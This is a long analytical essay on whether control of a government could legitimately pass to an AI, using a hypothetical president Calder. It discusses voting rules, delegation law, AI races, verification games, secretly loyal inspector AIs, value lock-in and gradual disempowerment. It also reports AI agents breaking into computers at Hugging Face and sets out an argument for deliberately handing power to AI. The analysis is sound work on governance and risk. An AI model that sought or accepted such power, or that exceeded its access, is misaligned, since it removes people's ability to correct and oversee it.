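Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine how well voting works as a way to choose an AI's values when nobody can prove which values it ought to have. They mostly discuss AI products. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat, they don't think it coerces you as long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, its refusal would be coercive, and the coercion would come from whoever chose its values. An AI that governs is like the second case, since nobody can switch to a different police force.

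Coercion of that kind needs a justification, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that a democratic justification has a bootstrapping problem. Every vote needs rules about who takes part, what the question is and how large a majority must be. Someone can reasonably reject those rules, and a vote to settle them would need its own rules. A working democracy mostly avoids the problem by using rules that people have lived under for years. The directors would have to invent theirs in a few weeks, knowing roughly which rules would give them the result they wanted.

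The choice of question alone can decide the outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank the AI first, control shared between the legislature and the courts second, and Calder third. Another 35 per cent rank Calder first, shared control second and the AI third. The remaining 25 per cent rank shared control first, the AI second and Calder third. The AI would beat Calder by 65 to 35 in a referendum, but lose to shared control by 60 to 40. The directors could leave shared control off the ballot and announce a large victory for the AI, even though most voters preferred shared control.

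Requiring a supermajority of 60 per cent wouldn't fix that, since the AI got 65 per cent. A two-thirds rule would have narrowly stopped it, but an AI with 67 per cent against Calder could still lose to shared control. A supermajority also doesn't show that the vote was free. Hitler's Enabling Act got more than two-thirds of the votes in a parliament whose communist members the government had arrested or driven into hiding. A supermajority does make it harder for a brief panic to produce a handoff. But if the rules also required two-thirds to end the AI's rule, just over a third of voters could keep it in power against the wishes of everyone else. It would be better to make the handoff harder to start than to end, for example by requiring two-thirds to start it and a simple majority to end it.

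In a constitutional convention, delegates meet to write or revise a constitution, and the public or its representatives then vote on the draft. A convention suits a decision like this better than a single referendum because the delegates can compare several arrangements and write limits into the one they choose. It also need not depend on Calder. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can require a convention, and three-quarters of the states must ratify the result. The president has no formal role. Some constitutions forbid certain changes. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles, so Germans could probably not authorise a general handoff without replacing their whole constitution.

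Conventions take months or years and might agree on very little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people with very different values could agree only on a lowest common denominator, too limited to regulate an AI properly. For a handoff, this might be a good outcome. If delegates could agree to let an AI operate the flood barriers but not to let it decide about abortion, the country would have authorised it only to operate the flood barriers. Giving it the other decisions as well, because somebody had to make them, would again coerce people without the justification that the vote was meant to provide.

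### Lending power to experts

Democracies already give considerable power to bodies that know more than the public does. Locke noted that even very strong powers can be limited to their purpose, giving the example of a sergeant who can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for workable limits in US administrative law, which covers how Congress delegates power to expert agencies. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about using AI to help regulate AI. But anyone handing control to an AI would face the problem he describes of knowing less than the delegate and being unsure whether it still shares their goals.

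The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power. An order to release water from the country's dams so as to minimise deaths from flooding, without cutting off any town's drinking water, would give an AI such a principle, while an order to "govern well" would be too vague. Requiring a principle keeps the choice of goals with elected people, but American courts have accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", so the legislature would need to be stricter than those courts have been.

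To delegate authority over "major questions," Congress must say so explicitly. Otherwise an agency might find a huge new power in a vague phrase in an old law, and a clever AI would be good at finding such phrases. Caputo adds that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may be too important to delegate without close human involvement.

Agencies must also explain themselves. A judge who can't tell whether an agency chose the right limit for a chemical can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than ones it made up later. Caputo thinks this might eventually work better with AI than with officials, because researchers may learn to inspect a system's reasoning directly. Current models' accounts of their own choices are too unreliable for a court to accept. Agencies also usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond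 to them, so a farmer downstream can warn that the dam's new schedule would drown her sheep.

Caputo's limits depend on a government with authority over the delegate. A court can strike down an agency's rule because the agency's staff will then stop enforcing it. Calder already ignores the courts, and an AI that ran the police could too. The limits would help citizens of a healthy democracy who wanted to give an AI control of the dams, but they can't create an authority over the AI where none is left.

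### Being heard and being in control

Inviting comments also doesn't give the public control. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, point out that whoever accepts the public's input has already decided what it can be about. The directors could consult every citizen about how their system should sentence burglars and never ask whether it should sentence anyone. Lazar and Pascal think the public should decide whether companies build AI that matches people at every mental task. So far, they say, a few people at a few companies have made that choice for everyone.

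Lazar and Pascal also describe how control could pass to AI without anyone authorising it. If an AI were better than people at making and enforcing rules, clubs, schools and workplaces would give it that work, and public agencies would follow. Because it did so well, people would let it choose which problems to work on and eventually let it set their priorities, all without a vote. A right to overrule the AI might not prevent this, since decades of experience with automation suggest that people who only supervise a machine are bad at stepping in when it matters. Lazar and Pascal conclude that institutions run by people must be able to control such systems and be expected to do so.

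*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six levels of public control, based on how much power has moved from a "unilateral authority" to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. The unilateral authority is whoever now decides alone, which in the Calder case would be the directors. The table applies the levels to a rule about when the company's system may help police to break up a protest.

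| Level | What the public does | The rule on protests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The directors write it |
| 1 | Informs | An assembly makes recommendations, and the directors do as they like with them |
| 2 | Specifies | The assembly writes the rule, which applies unless the directors amend or veto it by a procedure they fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The assembly's rule applies and the directors can't veto it |
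| 4 | Initiates | A new assembly meets automatically, for instance whenever the company installs a new model |
| 5 | Governs the process | Public bodies also decide when assemblies meet and what they may decide |

Most companies' experiments have stopped at level 1, which Lazar and Pascal call input. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI. It trained a research model on an edited version of those principles and later used one clause for a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board ranks higher on this scale because its decisions about individual posts bind the company. Its broader policy advice isn't binding, though, and Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

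A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly informed or unrepresentative process can bind it to a bad decision. They see the strongest case for giving up power where a decision has large effects on other people who can't easily opt out, and policing fits that description. They also allow decisions that bind for a fixed period, such as two years. They ask whether an authority can bind itself at all, legally or technically. Whatever the directors signed, the public would still be at level 1 if the directors kept the only means of retraining the system.

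Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that the public should help write the constitution that governs AI. In his view, a document a company writes for its own AI can make the AI's principles clearer but can't give them political authority, because the company is asking everyone to trust it with choices that belong to the public. He wants each country to write its own constitution and require developers to train their most advanced models on it. Each country would first run a campaign to teach people about AI, then collect their proposals through hearings and consultations. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would negotiate the text in private, and the public would then debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum.

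The public would then control the principles, but not how the AI applied them. To narrow that gap, Abiri suggests a collection of precedents, like case law. If a lending system had unfairly turned down applicants from minority neighbourhoods, for instance, developers would use the ruling on that case to train later models. He admits that nobody can keep retraining models already in use, so a valid complaint might help later applicants but not the person who made it. He also doubts that any AI, however democratic its origins, can take part in the arguments through which a community comes to accept its laws as its own. His proposal assumes that training a model on a document makes the model follow it.

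### A ruler with a fixed term

One commenter on Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers suggested making an AI "guardian" a branch of government, with a term of office and a sunset clause, so that its powers would end automatically unless renewed. At the end of the term, people could keep the guardian, elect a different model or abolish the post.

Another participant doubted that an AI that kept learning or improving itself would stay trustworthy for long. The first reply suggested appointing a model that never changes, so that power couldn't corrupt it. Locke would have seen the appeal, because he thought early peoples had trusted one good man to rule them and then suffered under successors "of another Stamp". An AI's successor could be an updated version of the same model. But a model that never changes can't learn from its mistakes, and Bentham's Bulldog wants any AI ruler to revise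 its values when it finds good reason to. A short term is a compromise, since the model stays the same while it serves and people then choose whether to replace it.

Roman dictators held emergency power for at most six months, and for centuries they gave it up. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar later held it for life. Both had loyal armies. A sunset clause for an AI would need more than a date in a statute. Even if the AI lost control of the police on time and had no part in counting the votes, enough officials would need to keep the skills to take over its work. Otherwise, citizens would have no one to run the hospitals if they used their legal right to remove it.

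### When there is no time to vote

Suppose the directors learn at midnight that Calder has ordered soldiers to seize their data centre at dawn and arrest the legislators who plan to impeach him that morning. Nobody could hold a referendum or a convention before dawn.

Locke uses two thieves to explain what such an emergency allows. The first threatens a traveller with a sword and demands his purse, which holds less than a shilling. The traveller may kill him. The second agrees to hold £100 while the traveller gets off his horse, then refuses to give it back. This thief has taken far more, but the traveller may not kill him, because the traveller can sue for the money. No court could give the traveller back his life if the first thief killed him, and he has no time to call on one while he is being threatened.

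A dictatorship with an obedient AI police force might also be a loss that no court could repair. On this reasoning the directors could lock the system, move or destroy the copy in the data centre, and warn the legislators. If they had good evidence that the system was safe to use, they might even have it disable the soldiers' vehicles. But the traveller who kills a robber doesn't gain a magistrate's powers, and the emergency would likewise justify the directors only in stopping the seizure. The emergency would end once the legislature could meet safely, which might be the same morning. The directors would then have to report what they had done and accept the legislature's decision about it.

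Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861. With Congress out of session and a civil war beginning, he let the army detain people without bringing them before a judge, then asked Congress to approve. Congress eventually passed a law that allowed it, but before then the chief justice ruled that Lincoln had no such power, and Lincoln ignored him. Calder also ignores court rulings, and would probably say that he has an emergency too. Locke accepts that rulers need some discretion to act for the public good where the law gives no guidance, and in this country that discretion belongs to Calder.

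If Calder's soldiers had already killed or imprisoned most of the legislators, stopping the seizure might not be enough. Judges, provincial governments and the surviving legislators would have a better claim than the directors to govern until an election. There would be a case for letting the system keep order only if none of them could act, and then only under the existing laws, for perhaps ninety days, with no power to postpone the election. Even then, it would have no right to rule in Locke's sense, because he says that people needn't obey laws made by anyone they haven't appointed. Citizens who followed its instructions would be doing so for their own safety.

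The directors would also need to know that the emergency was real. If they had heard about the soldiers only from their own system, which monitors communications far better than they can, all the evidence for putting it in charge would come from the system itself. Before acting, they should confirm the threat with someone who would gain nothing from a handoff, such as an officer who has seen the orders or a legislator from Calder's own party.

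## Choosing an AI so that a rival state does not win

Citizens in the Calder case might want an AI in charge even if they had no quarrel with Calder, because they fear the rival state more. Their argument has five steps:

1. The rival will soon have very powerful AI.
2. It would use that AI to conquer or coerce other countries.
3. A country in which people make the major decisions would be too slow to stop it.
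4. An AI with the final say at home would be fast enough, and better to live under than the rival.
5. So control should pass to that AI now, whether or not the citizens have agreed.

Most of this argument is prediction, and evidence could show that the rival is further behind, less aggressive or slower than people fear. But the argument also makes the moral claims that life under the rival would be worse than life under the AI, and that someone may impose one unchosen ruler on people to save them from another. No fact about the rival can establish the second claim.

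The danger from the rival is a reason to have a powerful AI, but not by itself a reason to obey one. Calder would say the danger is a reason to give the system to him, since he commands the armed forces. The case for handing control to the AI depends on the claim that human decisions are too slow.

### Whether human decisions would be too slow

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations, and that fatal mistakes will continue until a catastrophe makes everyone reconsider.

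A rival may well be quick, but speed matters most in cases such as missile defence, which people can authorise in advance. A decision to blockade a port or accept a ceasefire usually takes days, much of it spent finding out what the other side wants. Haste can also be dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A good AI might have reached the same conclusion sooner, but if two automated systems had been reacting to each other's alerts, people might not have had time to check.

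The claim that the rival is about to win also needs evidence, and public belief is weak evidence. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that most Americans agree. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he thinks the United States is ahead, though China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

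Governments have misjudged such races before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. In the Calder case, the best estimates of the rival's progress would come from intelligence agencies that answer to Calder.

### The same argument from the other side

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, writes in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that anyone who proposes caution always gets the reply "if we're stopped, they are going to rush ahead". By "they", Americans mean the Chinese, the Chinese mean the Americans, and Europeans or Indians mean both.

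Officials in the rival state could go through the same five steps with the names swapped. They would see a country that already has the world's most powerful AI, under a president who ignores his own courts. The danger is more immediate for them than for Calder's citizens.

One state may have a better case than the other for putting an AI in charge, because its rival is far more likely to conquer its neighbours. But each government will act on what its own leaders believe, so the state with the worse case may still do the same. If both put AI systems in charge, both peoples will have given up control and will still face a powerful rival. Two AI rulers with good values might make peace more easily than two presidents, but each would first need to know that the other's values were good.

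Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the difference between democracies and autocracies matters. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing their chip supply, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off accepting the offer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that denying chips to autocracies could put them a few years behind, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. He also wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like autocracies.

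Amodei has a commercial interest in democracies building AI quickly, because his company would build some of it, but his distinction is real. Voters, courts and newspapers can restrain an elected government that has powerful AI, at least while they still function, and a one-party state has much weaker restraints.

But Amodei's reasoning gives little support to handing control to an AI. If an AI has the final say and voters can't dismiss it, the country has lost the democratic control that made its lead preferable. People might still be better off if the AI's values were good, but then the argument depends on those values rather than democracy. His case is also weaker for a country like Calder's, because beating a foreign dictatorship doesn't prevent a seizure of power at home.

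People elsewhere disagree about which power to trust. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that across 12 countries, most of them middle-income, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the European Union. China came first in five places, including Pakistan and Malaysia. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both the others.

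A year earlier, Pew Research Center had surveyed a different set of 25 countries and found that a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Because the countries differ, the figures don't show that opinion has moved towards China. The answers partly reflect how people feel about a country in general. In Peru, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view.

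It takes much more trust to let a government dominate the world with AI than to let it regulate AI. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country more than any of the three powers. Many of the people who would have to live with the result would therefore disagree that the world would be safer if a particular power won the race.

### How a race could end

Aguirre argues that a race to build AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly everything can end in only four ways. The racers may stop, either by agreement or because someone forces them to. One may win and stop the others. The racers may destroy each other's ability to continue. Or several may reach superintelligence at about the same time.

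The first state to build the AI wins only if it stops its rivals from getting the same technology, which they will otherwise soon have. The rivals can foresee this, and a government that expects to be left helpless has a strong reason to steal the system, sabotage it or attack before it is finished. If no state wins, they all build as fast as possible, which leaves little time for the careful work that controlling an AI requires.

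Competition could also lead people to give up control willingly. Aguirre describes a military commander whose opponent uses AI. The commander's own AI keeps giving good advice, faster than he can understand the reasons for it, until his job is to click "yes, go ahead".

If Aguirre is right, supporters of the rivalry argument are recommending doing on purpose what a race would bring about anyway. They could reply that choosing a value-aligned AI is better than gradually coming to obey whichever system wins battles, and it would be if they had such an AI. But a country in a race saves time by testing less, so its evidence about the AI's values gets weaker as the pressure to hand over control grows.

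Aguirre concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. That seems too strong, because the Cold War lasted for decades without a nuclear war between the main rivals, despite some close calls. But the comparison is limited, because larger bombs were no harder to control than small ones, whereas Aguirre expects AI to become harder to control as it becomes more capable.

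### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state bidding for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an adaptation of Cold War deterrence. Rivals would start by spying. They might then secretly corrupt a training run or launch cyberattacks on data centres, and as a last resort they could bomb the data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain by racing ahead.

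This gives the directors in the Calder case a reason not to install their system suddenly. To other states, putting the world's most powerful AI in command of an army would look like a bid for dominance, whatever the directors said about its values.

Deterrence doesn't require rivals to sign an agreement or trust one another's AI, but they must be able to see each other's projects clearly. A state that misjudges a rival's project might bomb a harmless data centre, and one that waits too long might face a system that can defend itself. Even successful sabotage only delays a project. Deterrence also does little to protect people whose own government misuses AI, because a foreign state has no strong reason to attack a data centre that Calder is using to track journalists.

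Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres to make mistakes less likely. An AI could examine secret code on site and report only whether the owner was keeping to agreed limits, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read.

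### An AI that neither state controls

An inspecting AI of this kind would report breaches and leave governments to decide how to respond, so it wouldn't rule anyone. An AI that administered an agreement would have more power. It might hold the codes that advanced chips need to run, and it might stop a training run that broke the limits, without asking either government. If its decisions stood whenever a government disagreed, both states would have made a handoff, though only on the matters the agreement covered.

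An agreement to give control to an AI is attractive because neither state has to let the other win. A hypothetical game shows what the agreement would need. Each state can join the agreement or keep national control of its AI, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival joins | Rival keeps national control |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state joins** | 3 each | Home 0, rival 4 |
| **Home state keeps national control** | Home 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

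Without inspections, each state does better by keeping control, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other joins, and 1 rather than 0 if the other doesn't. So both keep control and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by joining.

Now suppose that the AI has a probability *p* of catching a state that secretly breaks the agreement, and that a state it catches gets 0. Cheating on a partner that has joined is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, while joining is worth 3. Joining is the better reply if *p* is above 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, cheating is worth 2.4.

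Better detection of cheating doesn't by itself get anyone to join. If the rival openly keeps national control, there is nothing hidden to detect, and a home state that joins alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Even if the AI would catch every cheat, two states that expect each other to stay out will both stay out, because neither can gain by joining alone.

Each state therefore also needs some confidence that the other will join. If the home state puts that chance at *q*, joining is worth 3*q* and keeping control is worth 4*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*). Joining is better when *q* is above 1 ÷ (4*p*). If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, *q* must be above 50 per cent, but if detection is 90 per cent likely, *q* need only be above about 28 per cent. A treaty that took effect only after both states had signed and opened their data centres would help too, because a state that signed alone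 would lose nothing.

The share of cheats the AI must catch also depends on how much the states think winning is worth. If a lone winner got 12 instead of 4, the AI would have to catch more than 75 per cent of cheats, so leaders who describe AI as a route to permanent supremacy make an agreement harder to sustain. Aguirre's argument has the opposite effect. If a lone winner had only a 50 per cent chance of controlling what it built, and losing control were worth 0, winning would be worth 2 on average, and cheating on a partner would be a mistake even without inspections.

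### Who builds the inspector

The game assumes that the AI is equally likely to catch either side cheating. Suppose the home state's engineers built the AI and secretly trained it to overlook their country's data centres. The home state could then cheat without being caught and get a payoff of 4.

The rival could refuse without being sure that there is a hidden bias. Suppose it puts the chance of one at *b*, and expects joining to bring it 0 if there is a bias and 3 if there isn't. Joining is then worth 3 × (1 − *b*) and staying out is worth 1, so the rival should join if *b* is below two-thirds. The threshold is that high only because the worst outcome scores 0. If the rival scores that outcome, being conquered, at −20, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

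Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 2007, scientists from the United Kingdom and Norway developed a device that would measure a nuclear warhead and show only a green or a red light, so that nobody learned the weapon's design. They built it together because neither side could trust equipment the other had made alone. One way to check such a device is to make several copies and let the inspectors choose one at random to take home and dismantle.

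Dismantling an AI model is far less informative, because researchers can copy it and study it for months without being able to rule out the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of. Building the model jointly would make such a loyalty harder to insert, but the same engineers might have to return for every update.

Each state could instead send its own AI inspector, and a report from either one would lead to a visit by people. A hidden bias in one inspector would matter less, but there would be more false alarms. If each AI wrongly reported 5 per cent of honest sites, and their mistakes were independent, together they would report almost 10 per cent. States that kept having to answer false accusations might leave the agreement.

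An AI that only reports breaches can work despite some mistrust, because people can check its reports. The two states would need to trust it much more if it could shut down a country's data centres, and whoever was allowed to retrain it would control it. If a joint committee had that power, the states would have created something close to the council with divided keys.

Public support for international rules is also weakest in China and the United States, where it matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Across the whole sample, the preference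 for international rules was small, about 3 percentage points, but stronger for AI in warfare. The experiment covered rules agreed between governments, so it doesn't show how people would feel about an AI enforcing them.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are a long way from building an inspector together. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

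A channel is useful only if governments know what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to tell each other about. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

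Later statements went further. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

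If both states kept that promise, the claim that human decisions are too slow would be much weaker, because a country loses less by waiting for a person when its rival waits too. But VOA reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have not yet agreed on which operations count as major. The promise might even allow a commander to click "yes, go ahead" at everything his AI proposes, as Aguirre's does.

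The race has continued alongside the talks. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

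Even a basic channel could help in the Calder case. If the rival saw troops around the company's data centre and guessed that someone was about to use the system for war, a message that the directors had locked the system might prevent an attack. But if the channel ran between governments, Calder's officials would decide whether to send the message.

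## What each choice does to people's ability to steer the future

If the home state and its rival ever let an AI enforce a treaty between them, the treaty could outlast both governments. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could make such a treaty permanent if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. People born a century later might want different terms but have no way to change them.

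Choosing a ruler can also decide who gets to choose afterwards. Collective steering is a people's ability to decide their future together. It requires them to form shared aims, act on them and correct their mistakes. Suppose a factory is poisoning a river. People first have to learn about it, argue, and agree that they want clean water. Then they need a state that can make the factory stop. If a minister chooses a treatment plant that doesn't work, they need to find out and replace the plant, and perhaps the minister.

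### Three rulers compared

| Ruler | Forming shared aims | Acting on them | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder with an obedient AI | People can't safely find out who agrees with them | The state acts fast, on Calder's aims | Calder corrects what he regards as a mistake |
| A value-aligned AI with the final say | People argue freely, but little depends on the outcome | The state acts well, on aims the AI accepts | The AI corrects the mistakes it can recognise |
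| A flawed democracy | People argue openly, often badly and with unequal influence | The state acts slowly, and sometimes not at all | Voters, courts and the press correct some mistakes, usually late |

An honest AI could tell Calder which of his policies were failing, so he might correct more mistakes than past dictators did, but he doesn't consider jailing journalists a mistake. He might also have good values, though a contributor to *How to make the future better*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks this unlikely and adds that a dictator has nobody to trade with. In a freer country, people who want wilderness and people who want cheap housing can bargain so that each group gets much of what it wants. A reader replied that competition among many groups might also derail progress in moral thinking.

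The value-aligned AI is harder to assess. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill lists things that help a society whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. He also lists conditions that let a society steer itself, including keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. An AI ruler could probably provide everything on the first list. It could also improve public debate, but citizens who won an argument would still have to persuade the AI before anything changed.

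The flawed democracy is bad at taking action, and it can vote away its ability to correct mistakes. Calder's country may be doing that now. The democracy's advantage is that people who think the government is wrong can remove it without first convincing it that they're right.

### How a regime could become permanent

Past regimes ended when rulers died, subjects revolted, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could let a regime preserve its values indefinitely. In MacAskill's summary, the rulers write a constitution, which could be very detailed, and train an AI that understands it and aims to enforce it. They make all police and military AI obey the constitution and look for anyone building systems that wouldn't. That removes the danger of revolt, and also of defection, because the regime no longer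 relies on people who might change sides.

Even a government of machines has a succession problem, because an AI that keeps learning may drift away from its original goals. The rulers can guard against this by storing copies of the first version in several places and occasionally reloading one to check on its successors. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, interpret the US Constitution.

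He adds more speculative possibilities. If Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate his personality closely, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Rulers who could design new people or digital minds could make them want to be ruled that way, and would then not need to watch them. A ruler might even alter himself so that he could never change his mind.

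Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how much uncertainty about the future disappears, leaving far fewer plausible long-run outcomes than before. This definition includes cases where rulers could change course but never will. Handing control to an AI that keeps revising its values might also lock something in, because the AI's way of deciding which changes are improvements might stay the same.

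The mechanism needs an AI that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it, and OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026 suggests nobody could yet build one. The regime also has to survive other countries. MacAskill thinks one country's lock-in would last indefinitely only if that country came to dominate the world or could keep its share of power.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. But for Calder's citizens, even fifty years under such a power would be a long time.

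### Losing influence without a decision

People could also lose the ability to steer the future without a coup or a handoff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. People visibly influence both by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also cannot work without human labour and cooperation, which gives people a less visible influence that the paper says may be more important.

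States need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them reasonably content.

AI could weaken both kinds of dependence at once. Suppose that taxes on wages now provide 70 per cent of a government's revenue, and that after twenty years of automation they provide 10 per cent, with taxes on AI companies making up the difference. A general strike would then threaten a tenth of the state's income instead of most of it, so ministers might pay less attention to the strikers even if they were no crueller than before.

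Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. But it had a working democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

Pensioners seem to be another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments take care not to offend them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But votes matter only if officials count them honestly and the police obey the winner. A state that has replaced both groups with AI depends on the AI to do these things.

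People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the problem, because people who once financed the state would now depend on it for their living. The companies could also spend money to influence the politicians who set the tax.

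People might get richer and enjoy better services even as their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires any AI to seize power or disobey its owner, so making each system do what its owner wants wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

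Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Every limit costs money, so companies will try to get around it, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

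### Choosing and drifting

Bentham's Bulldog argues roughly that if people are likely to lose control anyway, they might do better to give it up deliberately. He expects AI to become so much more capable than people that keeping humans in charge over very long periods would need an unusual amount of central coordination. He thinks the choice is mostly about which kind of AI ends up in control. Without a deliberate handoff, control would tend to go to whatever systems were good at making money or winning conflicts, while people who chose to hand it over could favour systems with good values.

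A deliberate handoff has other advantages over drift. People can debate the decision, refuse it or attach conditions, and they know whom to blame if it goes badly. In drift, one ministry or company after another stops reading what its AI recommends, and nobody asks the public to approve.

But a handoff doesn't remove the cause of the drift. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and an AI with the final say over the police and the economy would need them very little. Only its good values would make it serve them. A drifting democracy still has some officials who can refuse orders, some taxes that people can withhold and some elections that count. People who hand over everything at once give those up and rely on their confidence in the AI.

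The choice also depends on how certain it is that people will gradually lose control anyway. If the loss is certain, they should hand control to the best available recipient, but if they might prevent it, they should first find out what prevention would take. Kulveit and colleagues say there is no plan yet but that people can still intervene. Their pessimism therefore supports looking for better protections at least as much as it supports a handoff.

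People can also hand over control deliberately and then drift into depending on the system. If the directors installed their system above the president and a hundred ministries and companies then came to depend on it, people might have chosen only the first step.

### Whether people could take power back

Critics of a handoff say people should be very sure before making one because it is irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people can also be irreversible, because humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He doesn't see why it is safer for humans to hold power that they might later give to AI than for AI to hold power that it might later return. He would include a legal way to reverse an early handoff and would train the AI to worry about lock-in. He thinks current models already worry about it more than most people do.

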